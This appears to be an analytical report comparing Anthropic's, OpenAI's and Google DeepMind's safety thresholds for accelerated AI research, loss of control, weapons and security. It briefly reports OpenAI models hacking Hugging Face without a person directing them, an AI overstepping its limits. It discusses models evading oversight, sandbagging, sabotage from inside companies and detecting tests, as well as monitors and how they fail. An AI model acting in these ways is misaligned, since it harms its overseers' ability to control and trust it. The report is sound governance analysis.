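Call the normal rate of progress r per year. Under Anthropic's rule, progress runs at 2r for a year, so the extra progress is:

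(2r − r) × 1 = r

Under OpenAI's rule, a generation of improvement takes one-fifth of the usual time, so progress runs at 5r. If that lasts for m months, the extra progress is:

(5r − r) × m/12 = rm/3

The two amounts are equal when m = 3. Either way, the company ends up one year of normal progress ahead of where it would have been. The paper shows that the result also holds if abilities grow exponentially instead of linearly.

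The derivation assumes that "several months" means three. If OpenAI meant six, its rule would require twice as much extra progress as Anthropic's. OpenAI's example is a speed-up to four weeks per generation, so three months would mean about three generations in a row.

It also depends on both companies having the same baseline. The paper assumes that progress in 2024, OpenAI's baseline, was as fast as the average from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic stopped using those years in version 3.1, and since version 3.4 its threshold has also required progress to beat the fastest extended stretch. If that stretch was 1.5 times as fast as 2024, the two thresholds would amount to equal extra progress only if OpenAI's speed-up lasted four and a half months.

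Anthropic's doubling doesn't have to last a year, contrary to a third assumption. The policy defines a doubled rate as two years of progress in one, but that is a speed, like 60 miles an hour, which a driver can reach without travelling for an hour. Anthropic can also decide that it has met the test because it expects a doubling, possibly before it has made any extra progress.

Even if all three assumptions held, the tests would not pick out the same companies. A company that improved its models at 2r, double the old rate, for ten years would build up ten years of extra progress without ever meeting OpenAI's speed test. A company that improved them at 5r for three months and then fell back to r would finish the year with 5r × 3/12 + r × 9/12 = 2r, exactly double the usual year's progress. Meeting OpenAI's test would therefore usually mean making enough progress for Anthropic's, but not the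 reverse, so OpenAI's is harder to meet in practice.

The paper treats Google DeepMind's lower level as compatible with both, because "substantially" could mean any speed-up from modest to enormous. This is very weak agreement, since a threshold with no number can't conflict with another developer's.

### Mythos Preview, between two and five

The same paper applies its method to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Mythos Preview scored 161. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145. The annual rate of improvement was therefore:

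(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 = 43.6 points

The researchers calculated a baseline of 16.4 points a year from the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus, which scored 122, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 138. Progress towards Mythos Preview was 2.66 times as fast, above Anthropic's threshold of two and below OpenAI's of five. The ratio would be 3.29 if measured from Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only 61 days before Mythos Preview.

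The researchers read the scores off a chart, so each could be slightly wrong. Even if every score were off by a full point in whichever direction changes the ratio most, the ratio would still be between about 2.1 and 3.4.

The choice of starting point matters much more. Progress was slow between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, at 7 points in about nine months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of Opus 4.5 gives 23 points in 407 days, or 20.6 points a year, which is 1.26 times the baseline. Some of the jump to Mythos Preview may therefore have been catching up after that slow period.

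The ratio also can't show what caused the leap, but Anthropic's test requires a plausible link to the automation of research or engineering. A company can improve its AI suddenly by training a much bigger model, or because people found a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new method like this can speed up progress for a while even if AI did little to help discover it.

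Mythos Preview also could not have caused the progress that led to its own creation, so if AI was responsible, it was earlier models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests looking for other signs of the cause, such as a jump in the computing power used for training or unusually fast gains on tests of AI research. It also gives a reason to care less about the cause. If models become dangerous twice as fast, defenders have half the time to prepare, whether people or AI did the research.

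### Had Anthropic already reached its threshold?

In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its findings on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

In the public version of its August report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes this line from it: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator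 implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The dispute was therefore mainly about how Anthropic had described a borderline case. Its "less than two" was accurate as a central estimate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

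On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader study. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

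The main published evidence is again Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

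METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Readers can't check this because, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. That is a real concern, but the redactions leave METR's judgment as the best evidence the public has about the cause.

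Cotra took METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The rate had about doubled, and AI was plausibly the main reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the last part of the test also seemed to be met, because METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

Cotra's conclusion is reasonable, but the two baselines in version 3.4 make it less certain. METR compared recent progress with the average over 19 months, while Anthropic's policy requires double the rate of the fastest extended stretch. On the scores used in the Mythos Preview calculation, Anthropic's models gained about 13.3 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4.5, but 16.4 a year in the faster first part of that period, so twice the average would be only 1.6 times the faster rate.

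The other baseline is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If progress had doubled from r to 2r, and AI had caused 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised the rate to 1.2r. The rate would then have to reach 2.4r to meet Anthropic's test. METR's estimates are far too uncertain to settle whether the true rate is 2r or 2.4r, but they show that whether the test is met depends heavily on how one reads the word "baseline".

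### Met on expectation

Anthropic disclosed its determination in documents for its planned share sale. On 2 November, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." and not on what it had observed from current models. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

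Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before that filing. In the model's system card, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. It added that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to replace Anthropic's research staff.

The two statements are consistent because the system card describes what one model can do now, while the filing describes the pace of Anthropic's research and where the company expects it to go. Weapons thresholds don't usually cause this confusion, since a particular model either gives dangerous help or doesn't. A rate of progress describes a company and a series of models, so there may never be a single model that crosses the threshold.

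Anthropic also told investors that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A developer that waits for proof would probably repeat that mistake, so acting on expectation has a clear advantage.

However, outsiders can't test the forecast, because Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share. Still, this determination went against the company's interest in moving quickly, since the threshold comes with plans for closer monitoring, tighter security and outside review. A secret forecast would be far more worrying if a company used it to decide that a threshold had *not* been met.

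### How the others would judge the same evidence

A doubling of the rate of progress would fall well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a fivefold speed-up. So would the threefold rate at the top of METR's range. But a doubling would almost certainly meet the High threshold if Cotra is even roughly right that doubling progress takes ten times the labour, because an AI system that multiplies researchers' output by ten is worth much more than the one assistant per researcher that High requires.

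Google DeepMind would find it hard to deny that a doubling was substantial. Its lower level might well apply to a company in Anthropic's position, provided that use of the model had already caused the doubling.

Neither company's earlier determinations show how it would handle such a case. In the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI judged the model to be below High for AI self-improvement, its name for this category. That November, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the company's Critical Capability Levels, including the two for AI research. Both judgments are more than a year old and concern much weaker models than those of late 2026, so they don't conflict with Anthropic's.

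Expecting a doubling next year would not be enough to meet either company's speed test. OpenAI's test requires several months of fivefold progress, and Google DeepMind's requires a speed-up that has already happened. OpenAI could still act sooner under its tests of ability, if it decided that a model was as useful as a research assistant or better than a human researcher. Google DeepMind could act sooner only under its higher level, which requires a model that can do a whole team's work.

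## What happened to thresholds for autonomous replication and loss of control?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began with a category for autonomy, but none of their current voluntary frameworks has a threshold for a model that can copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic now has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that can reach sensitive assets. Google DeepMind has one for models that are good at avoiding oversight. OpenAI has only research categories, plus some exploratory levels in its legal document. These entries cover different things, so one model can rank above another under one entry and below it under a different entry.

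### From escape to sabotage

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) shows what early frameworks meant by autonomy. A model reached "Autonomy level 1" if it could acquire resources and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself" on hardware it rented. Such a model could keep running after one computer was switched off, and could get more money or machines when it ran short.

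Google DeepMind's first autonomy threshold was not quite a threshold for loss of control, because the company classed autonomy as a misuse risk. It was mainly concerned about people using an autonomous model to do harm, and left AI systems that act against humans to future versions of its framework.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy also had a threshold for autonomous replication. In version 2.0, released in October 2024, the company turned it into a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would not have to apply them. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold while it came to understand the threats better, and that it had since decided the abilities it first described did not call for ASL-3.

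Anthropic then shifted its focus from models that escape to models that do damage from inside the company. In version 2.2 (May 2025), it associated its lower AI research threshold with "autonomous internal sabotage". Once a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Version 3.0 (February 2026) added a separate threshold for misaligned systems. Version 3.4 mentions replication only in its history of changes.

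OpenAI's beta framework of December 2023 had a category called model autonomy. On 15 April 2025, version 2 replaced it with AI self-improvement, which has High and Critical thresholds. Other parts of autonomy became research categories, which have no such thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists these as long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). OpenAI said it was still working on threat models and tests for them.

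According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A model that can hide its abilities is dangerous partly because nobody can measure them well, so the worst cases of autonomous replication and loss of control are the least likely to qualify as measurable.

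*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, rejects OpenAI's view that these risks were too immature for thresholds. It cites RepliBench, a benchmark published that same week, as evidence that models were already close to replicating autonomously. This is a good argument that replication was measurable, which was one of OpenAI's own criteria, but it doesn't show that replication would be severe. Anthropic's original threshold had failed on severity.

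### Google DeepMind's reasoning levels

By September 2025, Google DeepMind had dropped its autonomy level and was trying out two levels for "instrumental reasoning", a model's ability to work out how to achieve a goal. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) defines both levels in terms of a model's situational awareness (its ability to work out and use details of the setting it runs in) and stealth (its ability to get around basic oversight).

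A model reached level 1 if it had enough of both skills that, without extra safeguards, Google DeepMind could not rule out its "significantly undermining human control". For this level, the company suggested an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. A model reached level 2 if the company could not rule out the same risk even while monitoring what the model wrote, including its notes to itself. The company had no safeguard to suggest for level 2, only research in progress. Both levels were illustrative, and the company set no rule for when the risk would be acceptable.

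Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, turned level 1 into the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness, with almost the same wording, and removed level 2. It also merged misalignment and AI research into one risk category. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI researcher, presumes Google merged them because the two risks involve similar threats and safeguards.

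Google DeepMind must now periodically assess the misalignment risk from a model that reaches the surviving level, and must add safeguards if the risk from internal use is unacceptable. But the level covers only significant harm, and Google DeepMind now expects misalignment to become severe at its two AI research thresholds. A model that could evade every monitor but was mediocre at AI research would therefore stay at the lower level. Level 2 would have covered such a model, though the combination may be unlikely because both abilities depend on general reasoning.

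The GovAI researcher calls the new level's definition "notably vague" and finds it unclear which tests would determine whether a model had reached it. The researcher also considers this arguably the most important tracked level to get right.

### Skills and situations

Anthropic's threshold (version 3.4, July 2026) is for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". People must rely heavily on the system, and it must have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The threshold doesn't require the system to be inclined to do this.

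The first two of the three conditions concern how much people depend on the system and what it can access, and only the last is a skill. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that AI companies use extensively in their own work. Such a system might influence how the company trains the next model, or tamper with evidence about that model's safety.

A company can therefore move a model over this threshold without changing the model, for example by letting it edit training code without review. The table compares this threshold with the others.

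| Entry | Version | Skill | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: autonomy level 1 (dropped) | 1.0, May 2024 | Acquires resources and runs copies of itself | None |
| Google DeepMind: stealth and situational awareness | 3.1, April 2026 | Understands its setting and gets around basic oversight | None in the definition |
| Anthropic: misaligned systems | 3.4, July 2026 | Moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge | Heavy reliance and extensive access |
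| OpenAI: research categories | 2, April 2025 | Replication, long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, with no set levels | None |
| OpenAI: loss of control, tier 3 | Legal framework, May 2026 | Outperforms the best human experts and evades monitoring | None |

Once a model reaches the stealth level, Google DeepMind's requirements depend on how the model will be used. The company must find the remaining risk acceptable before any external release or "high-risk" internal use, such as building security systems or automating AI research. Low-risk internal uses do not need that decision.

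OpenAI's legal framework covers loss of control, which is also a risk category in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI calls its tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. At tier 2, a model is about as good as a human expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of detection. At tier 3, it outperforms the best experts, and monitoring its chain of thought can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

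Tier 3 resembles the level 2 that Google DeepMind dropped a month earlier, but it is much harder to reach because it requires superhuman ability, which Google DeepMind's level did not. One of OpenAI's examples for tier 3 is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". Tier 3 therefore brings back part of the old idea of autonomy, but sets the threshold far above renting a server and running a copy of the model on it.

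### Why a benchmark isn't enough

A benchmark can measure a model's skill but not how a company uses the model. If a model does n sensitive tasks a year, attempts sabotage on a fraction q of them, and succeeds in a fraction s of those attempts, the expected annual number of successful acts of sabotage is n × q × s.

If q is one in a million and s is 20%, a company that gives the model 1,000 sensitive tasks a year should expect 0.0002 successful acts a year, or one every 5,000 years, while a company that gives it 10 million should expect two a year. The model would get the same benchmark score at both companies.

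A test of stealth mainly helps to estimate s, and even that estimate depends on how well each company checks the model's work. Estimating q is harder. If a model attempts no sabotage in 10,000 independent tests, the tests show with 95% confidence only that q is below about 3 in 10,000. Over 10 million tasks, that would still allow up to 3,000 attempts, of which 600 would succeed. Showing that q is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests with no attempts.

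Even then, the model would have to behave the same way in tests as in real work. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always meet the standard it recommends for misaligned systems, because models may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

### The evidence developers offer

The simplest argument for safety is that a model isn't capable of causing the harm. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, presents tests of the two skills in the capability level that the company tracks. A model that fails these tests is very unlikely to be able to scheme successfully in real use, and the researchers made this argument for the latest Gemini models at the time. The argument no longer applies once a model passes the tests, and it assumes that a model that failed was trying to pass.

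Anthropic expects to need other evidence as models improve. Its recommendations for the industry include limiting what each model can reach, reviewing the code it writes, monitoring its use inside the company, and showing that it has no tendency to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic itself makes a narrower firm commitment, which is to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly more misalignment risk than the models it has already analysed.

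Google DeepMind also relies on more than tests of skill. The loss-of-control chapter in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about four pages on whether the model reached the tracked level and about eleven more on a "holistic assessment" of the risk, including the assumptions behind it. A separate part covers whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions.

OpenAI has put more weight on monitoring and incident reporting. In August 2026, it described a system that checks a model's internal activity as it works and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. In September, the company published six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour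 by its models, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

This evidence suits the problem better than a benchmark score, because it covers what models do in real work and how well people watch them. But it is much harder for outsiders to check, because they can rerun a public benchmark but can't inspect a company's permissions or monitoring records. A lack of reported incidents could mean that the models behaved well or that the monitors missed something.

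### Is this where developers differ most?

Developers probably differ more here than on any other threat. Their AI research thresholds range from a twofold to a fivefold speed-up, but those can be compared because both are rates of progress. Google DeepMind's threshold for loss of control depends on a model's skill and Anthropic's on its situation. These have no common scale, so neither threshold is stricter than the other. A highly skilled deceiver that a company keeps away from anything important could meet Google DeepMind's definition but not Anthropic's. A moderately deceptive model with control of a company's training code could meet Anthropic's, but it would not meet Google DeepMind's if basic oversight reliably caught it.

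The three companies agree more about where the danger is. Anthropic's first concern is AI systems working inside AI companies. Google DeepMind put misalignment in the same category as AI research, and OpenAI kept thresholds for self-improvement when it demoted replication. All three monitor how their own staff use models.

The remaining differences may well reflect real uncertainty. Biologists can describe the steps from a pathogen to an epidemic, but nobody can describe with similar confidence how a deceptive model would cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's first replication threshold would have required strict safeguards for abilities that the company later decided did not need them, which shows the risk of guessing too early. Using both kinds of threshold may also help for now, because a skill threshold can identify a dangerous model before anyone trusts it, and a situation threshold can identify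 a company that trusts a mediocre model too much.

Uncertainty is a weaker reason for having no threshold at all. A company that doesn't understand a threat can set a provisional threshold that applies whenever it can't rule out the danger, as Google DeepMind has done. Thresholds for loss of control also restrict developers' own use of their models, so developers have a commercial reason to leave them vague.

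OpenAI's position became harder to defend in July 2026, when its models hacked Hugging Face without a person directing them. Experts quoted by Nolan (2026) thought the models might have crossed a line in OpenAI's policies. The thresholds in OpenAI's current framework that best fit the incident are those for cyberattack, which measure how well a model can hack. A model that defied its instructions in the same way but was a poor hacker might reach no threshold.

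## Can one developer's levels be translated into another's?

One developer's levels translate only loosely into another's. Of 26 comparisons between the current levels of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, four are close matches and eight are partial. In the other fourteen, one company has a level and the other has none. Even where two levels match closely, the companies may respond to them very differently. Anthropic's ASL-3 is a set of safeguards rather than a level of capability, so it isn't equivalent to OpenAI's High or a Google DeepMind Critical Capability Level, though the three are often treated as equivalent.

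### AI Safety Levels are safeguards

An AI Safety Level is not equivalent to OpenAI's High or Google DeepMind's CCLs, because it describes the measures a company takes in response to a model's capabilities rather than the capabilities themselves.

Anthropic's first policy used the term "AI Safety Level" for both models and safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic restricted the term to groups of safeguards and introduced capability thresholds as a separate concept.

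In version 3.4 (July 2026), both of Anthropic's weapons thresholds call for protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and the higher one extends them to more uses. Matching ASL-3 to High through the lower threshold would therefore also match it to Critical through the higher one. Anthropic can also apply ASL-3 to a model as a precaution, so the label doesn't prove that the model has a dangerous ability.

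Version 3 also stopped requiring the next level of safeguards each time a model reached a new level of ability. Appendix B of the current policy keeps the levels only as names for protections that Anthropic already maintains. For more capable models, Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument a developer should make and the attackers that argument should cover. The policy therefore contains no ASL-4 list to compare with OpenAI's requirements at Critical.

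### The translation table

In the table, "close" means a model at one company's level would probably also reach the other's. "Partial" means the levels overlap, but a model could easily reach only one. "Absent" means only one of the two companies has such a level, and a dash means neither does. The table covers version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's (April 2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's (April 2025).

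| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic and Google DeepMind | OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Non-novel weapons | CBRN uplift level 1 | High | Close | Partial | Partial |
| New weapons | Novel weapons | None | Critical | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Weapons, lesser harm | None | CBRN tracked level | None | – | Absent | Absent |
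| Cyberattack, lower level | None | Cyber uplift level 1 | High | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Cyberattack, higher level | None | None | Critical | Absent | – | Absent |
| AI as a research assistant | None | None | High | Absent | – | Absent |
| Faster AI progress | Automated R&D, speed test | ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Critical, speed test | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Fully automated AI research | Automated R&D, ability test | ML R&D automation level 1 | Critical, ability test | Close | Close | Close |
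| Loss of control | Misaligned systems | Stealth and situational awareness tracked level | Research categories only | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Manipulation | None | Harmful manipulation level 1 | None | – | Absent | Absent |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's levels for known weapons match closely because both concern people with basic technical training. Their remaining differences matter mainly for borderline models. Google DeepMind's level only partly matches each of them because it classifies attackers by resources, considers expected harm, and includes radiological and nuclear weapons.

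The levels for new weapons match only partly because a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level without replacing a scarce specialist, for example by making a known biological agent without human help.

OpenAI's High cyber level overlaps with Google DeepMind's only cyber level, but OpenAI's mainly concerns automation, while Google DeepMind's mainly concerns expected harm. A model at OpenAI's Critical level would almost certainly have passed Google DeepMind's level too, but Google DeepMind has no higher cyber level that would trigger further requirements.

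The three companies agree most closely on fully automated AI research. A system that could do all of a company's AI research would meet Anthropic's test. It would also meet Google DeepMind's if it cost about as much as the staff. OpenAI would probably count it as superhuman, since it could work faster than people. The speed tests match only partially because they require very different amounts of acceleration. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has a counterpart to OpenAI's High level, which covers a model that is a good research assistant.

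On loss of control, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both consider a model's ability to evade oversight, but Anthropic's threshold also requires that the model be heavily relied on and have access to sensitive assets.

Only Google DeepMind has a manipulation level, which it calls exploratory. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and now handles it through other policies.

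The totals would change if the table divided the dangers differently, but the agreement would still be concentrated in known weapons and automated research.

### What the known-weapons levels require

At the levels for known weapons, the three companies use similar tools to prevent misuse. They monitor how people use the model, control who has access, and search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the model's safeguards. They differ in how they decide whether these measures are good enough.

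Anthropic requires its filters to be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are AI systems that screen exchanges for dangerous content. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and describes its detailed list as illustrative. Google DeepMind requires the remaining risk to be acceptable and supports that judgment with a safety case.

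Anthropic's minimum would be easier to check, because testers could compare new filters with old ones. But attackers improve, so filters that were adequate in 2025 may not stay adequate. Anthropic also expects to keep users and small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, though it doesn't guarantee this.

None of the three companies halts development at this point, and their limits on internal use are modest. Since 2024, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has relied on access controls and monitoring for internal use. Google DeepMind requires misuse safeguards only for external release and thinks background checks and access restrictions adequately address misuse by staff. OpenAI requires its High security controls during development, but requires its misuse safeguards only before external release.

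At its High level, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment only for cyber capabilities. However, it lists a misalignment report as a "potential response" if a model that is High in any category can also carry out a long attack without human direction.

### Security on RAND's scale

RAND defines each of its five security levels by the strongest attackers a developer could probably stop from stealing a model's weights. The table places the companies' stated levels on that scale.

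| RAND level | Attackers | Where developers use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Nowhere |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Google DeepMind's starting point for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Google DeepMind, for accelerated AI research |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Google DeepMind, for automated AI research; Anthropic's industry recommendation for novel weapons and automated R&D |
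| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies | Nowhere |

Google DeepMind recommends what it calls "Security Level 2+" for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation. It starts with RAND's second level and adds protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. The extra measures may include a dedicated insider-risk team, checks on training data for tampering, simulated attacks by well-resourced opponents, and a 24-hour response team. Because these measures address many of the attackers at RAND's third level, 2+ is best understood as falling between levels 2 and 3.

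Google DeepMind adopts RAND's security goals but not its list of concrete measures, so outsiders can't use that list to check compliance. The company can also accept a lower security level if it judges that level adequate.

ASL-3 is harder to match to a RAND security level because Anthropic's current policy doesn't assign it one. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders pressured by a state from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must protect against, so ASL-3 falls short of RAND's third level on insiders. Anthropic reasoned that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people access to a model without safeguards. By contrast, Google DeepMind added insider protections for a similar weapons threshold in 2026.

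OpenAI doesn't use RAND's scale. Its High security standard lists practices such as encryption, separated networks, multi-person approval for critical changes, and outside audits. Many of these resemble the measures in 2+, which suggests the standard falls between levels 2 and 3. This placement is rough because a list of practices doesn't establish which attackers those practices would stop.

OpenAI uses the same security standard for High models in all three categories. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for models that accelerate AI research, because a thief could use a stolen model to develop other dangerous abilities.

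No developer has promised level 4 unconditionally. Google DeepMind stresses that the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic's plan for automated R&D includes ambitious security research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, but the company could complete these projects without reaching level 4.

### The same ability with different consequences

Suppose a model can do everything that any AI research team does, better than the people on the team and at about the same cost. It would reach both OpenAI's Critical level, which covers "fully automated AI R&D", and Google DeepMind's higher research level, which covers a model that "can fully automate" any such team's work. The two levels are worded very similarly but have different consequences.

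| | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind: ML R&D automation level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Further development | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards and security controls | May continue if the company judges security adequate |
| Internal use | Safeguards required, but not specified in the framework | Safety case and approval for high-risk uses |
| External release | Safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | Safety case and approval |
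| Security for weights | Not specified in the framework | RAND level 4 recommended for the whole field |

As written, the frameworks would require only OpenAI to stop developing the model. But Google DeepMind would need approval before using it to automate AI research, the work that makes it most dangerous.

Anthropic's threshold also matches, but leads to a third response. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, and have outside experts review its Risk Reports. It makes no general promise to halt development. Its recommendations for the industry go much further and include controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't bypass.

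The difference may be smaller in practice, because OpenAI decides for itself which safeguards are enough to end its halt. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but Astra became Critical before the update.

With Astra, OpenAI paused only the work that didn't meet its new security requirements. According to OpenAI's September update, the two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face incident, and it restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra Critical. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. It had planned to limit advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first.

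OpenAI still had substantial safeguards during those weeks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted copies of the model and alignment tests that could block internal use. Development could continue wherever the new safeguards were in place, so OpenAI's response to Critical was closer to Google DeepMind's procedure than the word "halt" suggests.

OpenAI may also be moving away from tying safety requirements to capability levels. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Google DeepMind requires a safety case only when a model reaches a CCL. Under the OpenAI proposal, a model below High could need similar documentation during training.

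### What Google DeepMind's tracked levels add

Google DeepMind applies a lighter process to models that reach a Tracked Capability Level than to those that reach a Critical Capability Level. It must still find the remaining risk acceptable before external release, but it doesn't require a safety case or recommend a particular security level. Tracked levels also have no alert thresholds to give early warning.

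The weapons tracked level fills much of the gap below the critical one, because it covers the same attackers but less harm. For some models, it may be the better translation of OpenAI's High. For example, a model might enable novices to make a known chemical weapon that would probably kill dozens of people. OpenAI could rate it High, because the wording of that threshold sets no minimum number of deaths. Google DeepMind would place it only at the tracked level if it considered dozens of deaths significant but not severe.

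For AI research, Google DeepMind's tracked level corresponds less closely to OpenAI's High level because it is based on stealth and situational awareness, not research ability. A model that was an excellent research assistant but poor at evading oversight could be High at OpenAI without reaching any Google DeepMind level for research or misalignment.

The gap may matter most for cyberattack, where Google DeepMind has no tracked level. Only Google's general safety rules apply to a model below Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold, even if OpenAI would rate that model High. Google DeepMind may add a tracked level as its understanding of the threats develops.

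## Do comparably capable models get the same determination?

Similar models often get different determinations. Since mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have applied stronger biological safeguards to their leading models, at first because they could not rule out that the models were dangerous. Google DeepMind did not conclude that its leading 2025 models had reached its own biological threshold. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had fairly similar results on outside cyber tests in spring 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview but restricted access to it anyway.

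### How to tell whether models are comparable

Developers mostly test their own models, with their own questions, graders and computing budgets. Outsiders who give the same test to several companies' models provide better evidence of whether those models are comparably capable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, uses a set of virology troubleshooting questions, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated corporate network for models to attack.

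OpenAI uses 322 of SecureBio's questions. Each describes a laboratory problem, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who tried the test averaged 22.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also uses the test as evidence about the company's threshold for non-novel weapons.

Even a shared test can produce several scores for one model. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 63.1% if they counted as right ones. SecureBio leaves refusals out, and gave a pre-release version of Astra 57.8%. Astra refused about 7.3% of OpenAI's questions, so SecureBio's method would have turned OpenAI's result into:

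55.8 ÷ (100 − 7.3) = 60.2%

The remaining difference of about two points may be due to chance or changes in the model. Two companies could therefore report scores seven points apart for equally capable models only because they treated refusals differently.

Rankings also depend on the test. Astra's virology score was the highest SecureBio had seen, but OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored slightly higher on a SecureBio test of knowledge about human pathogens (66.5% against 65.9%).

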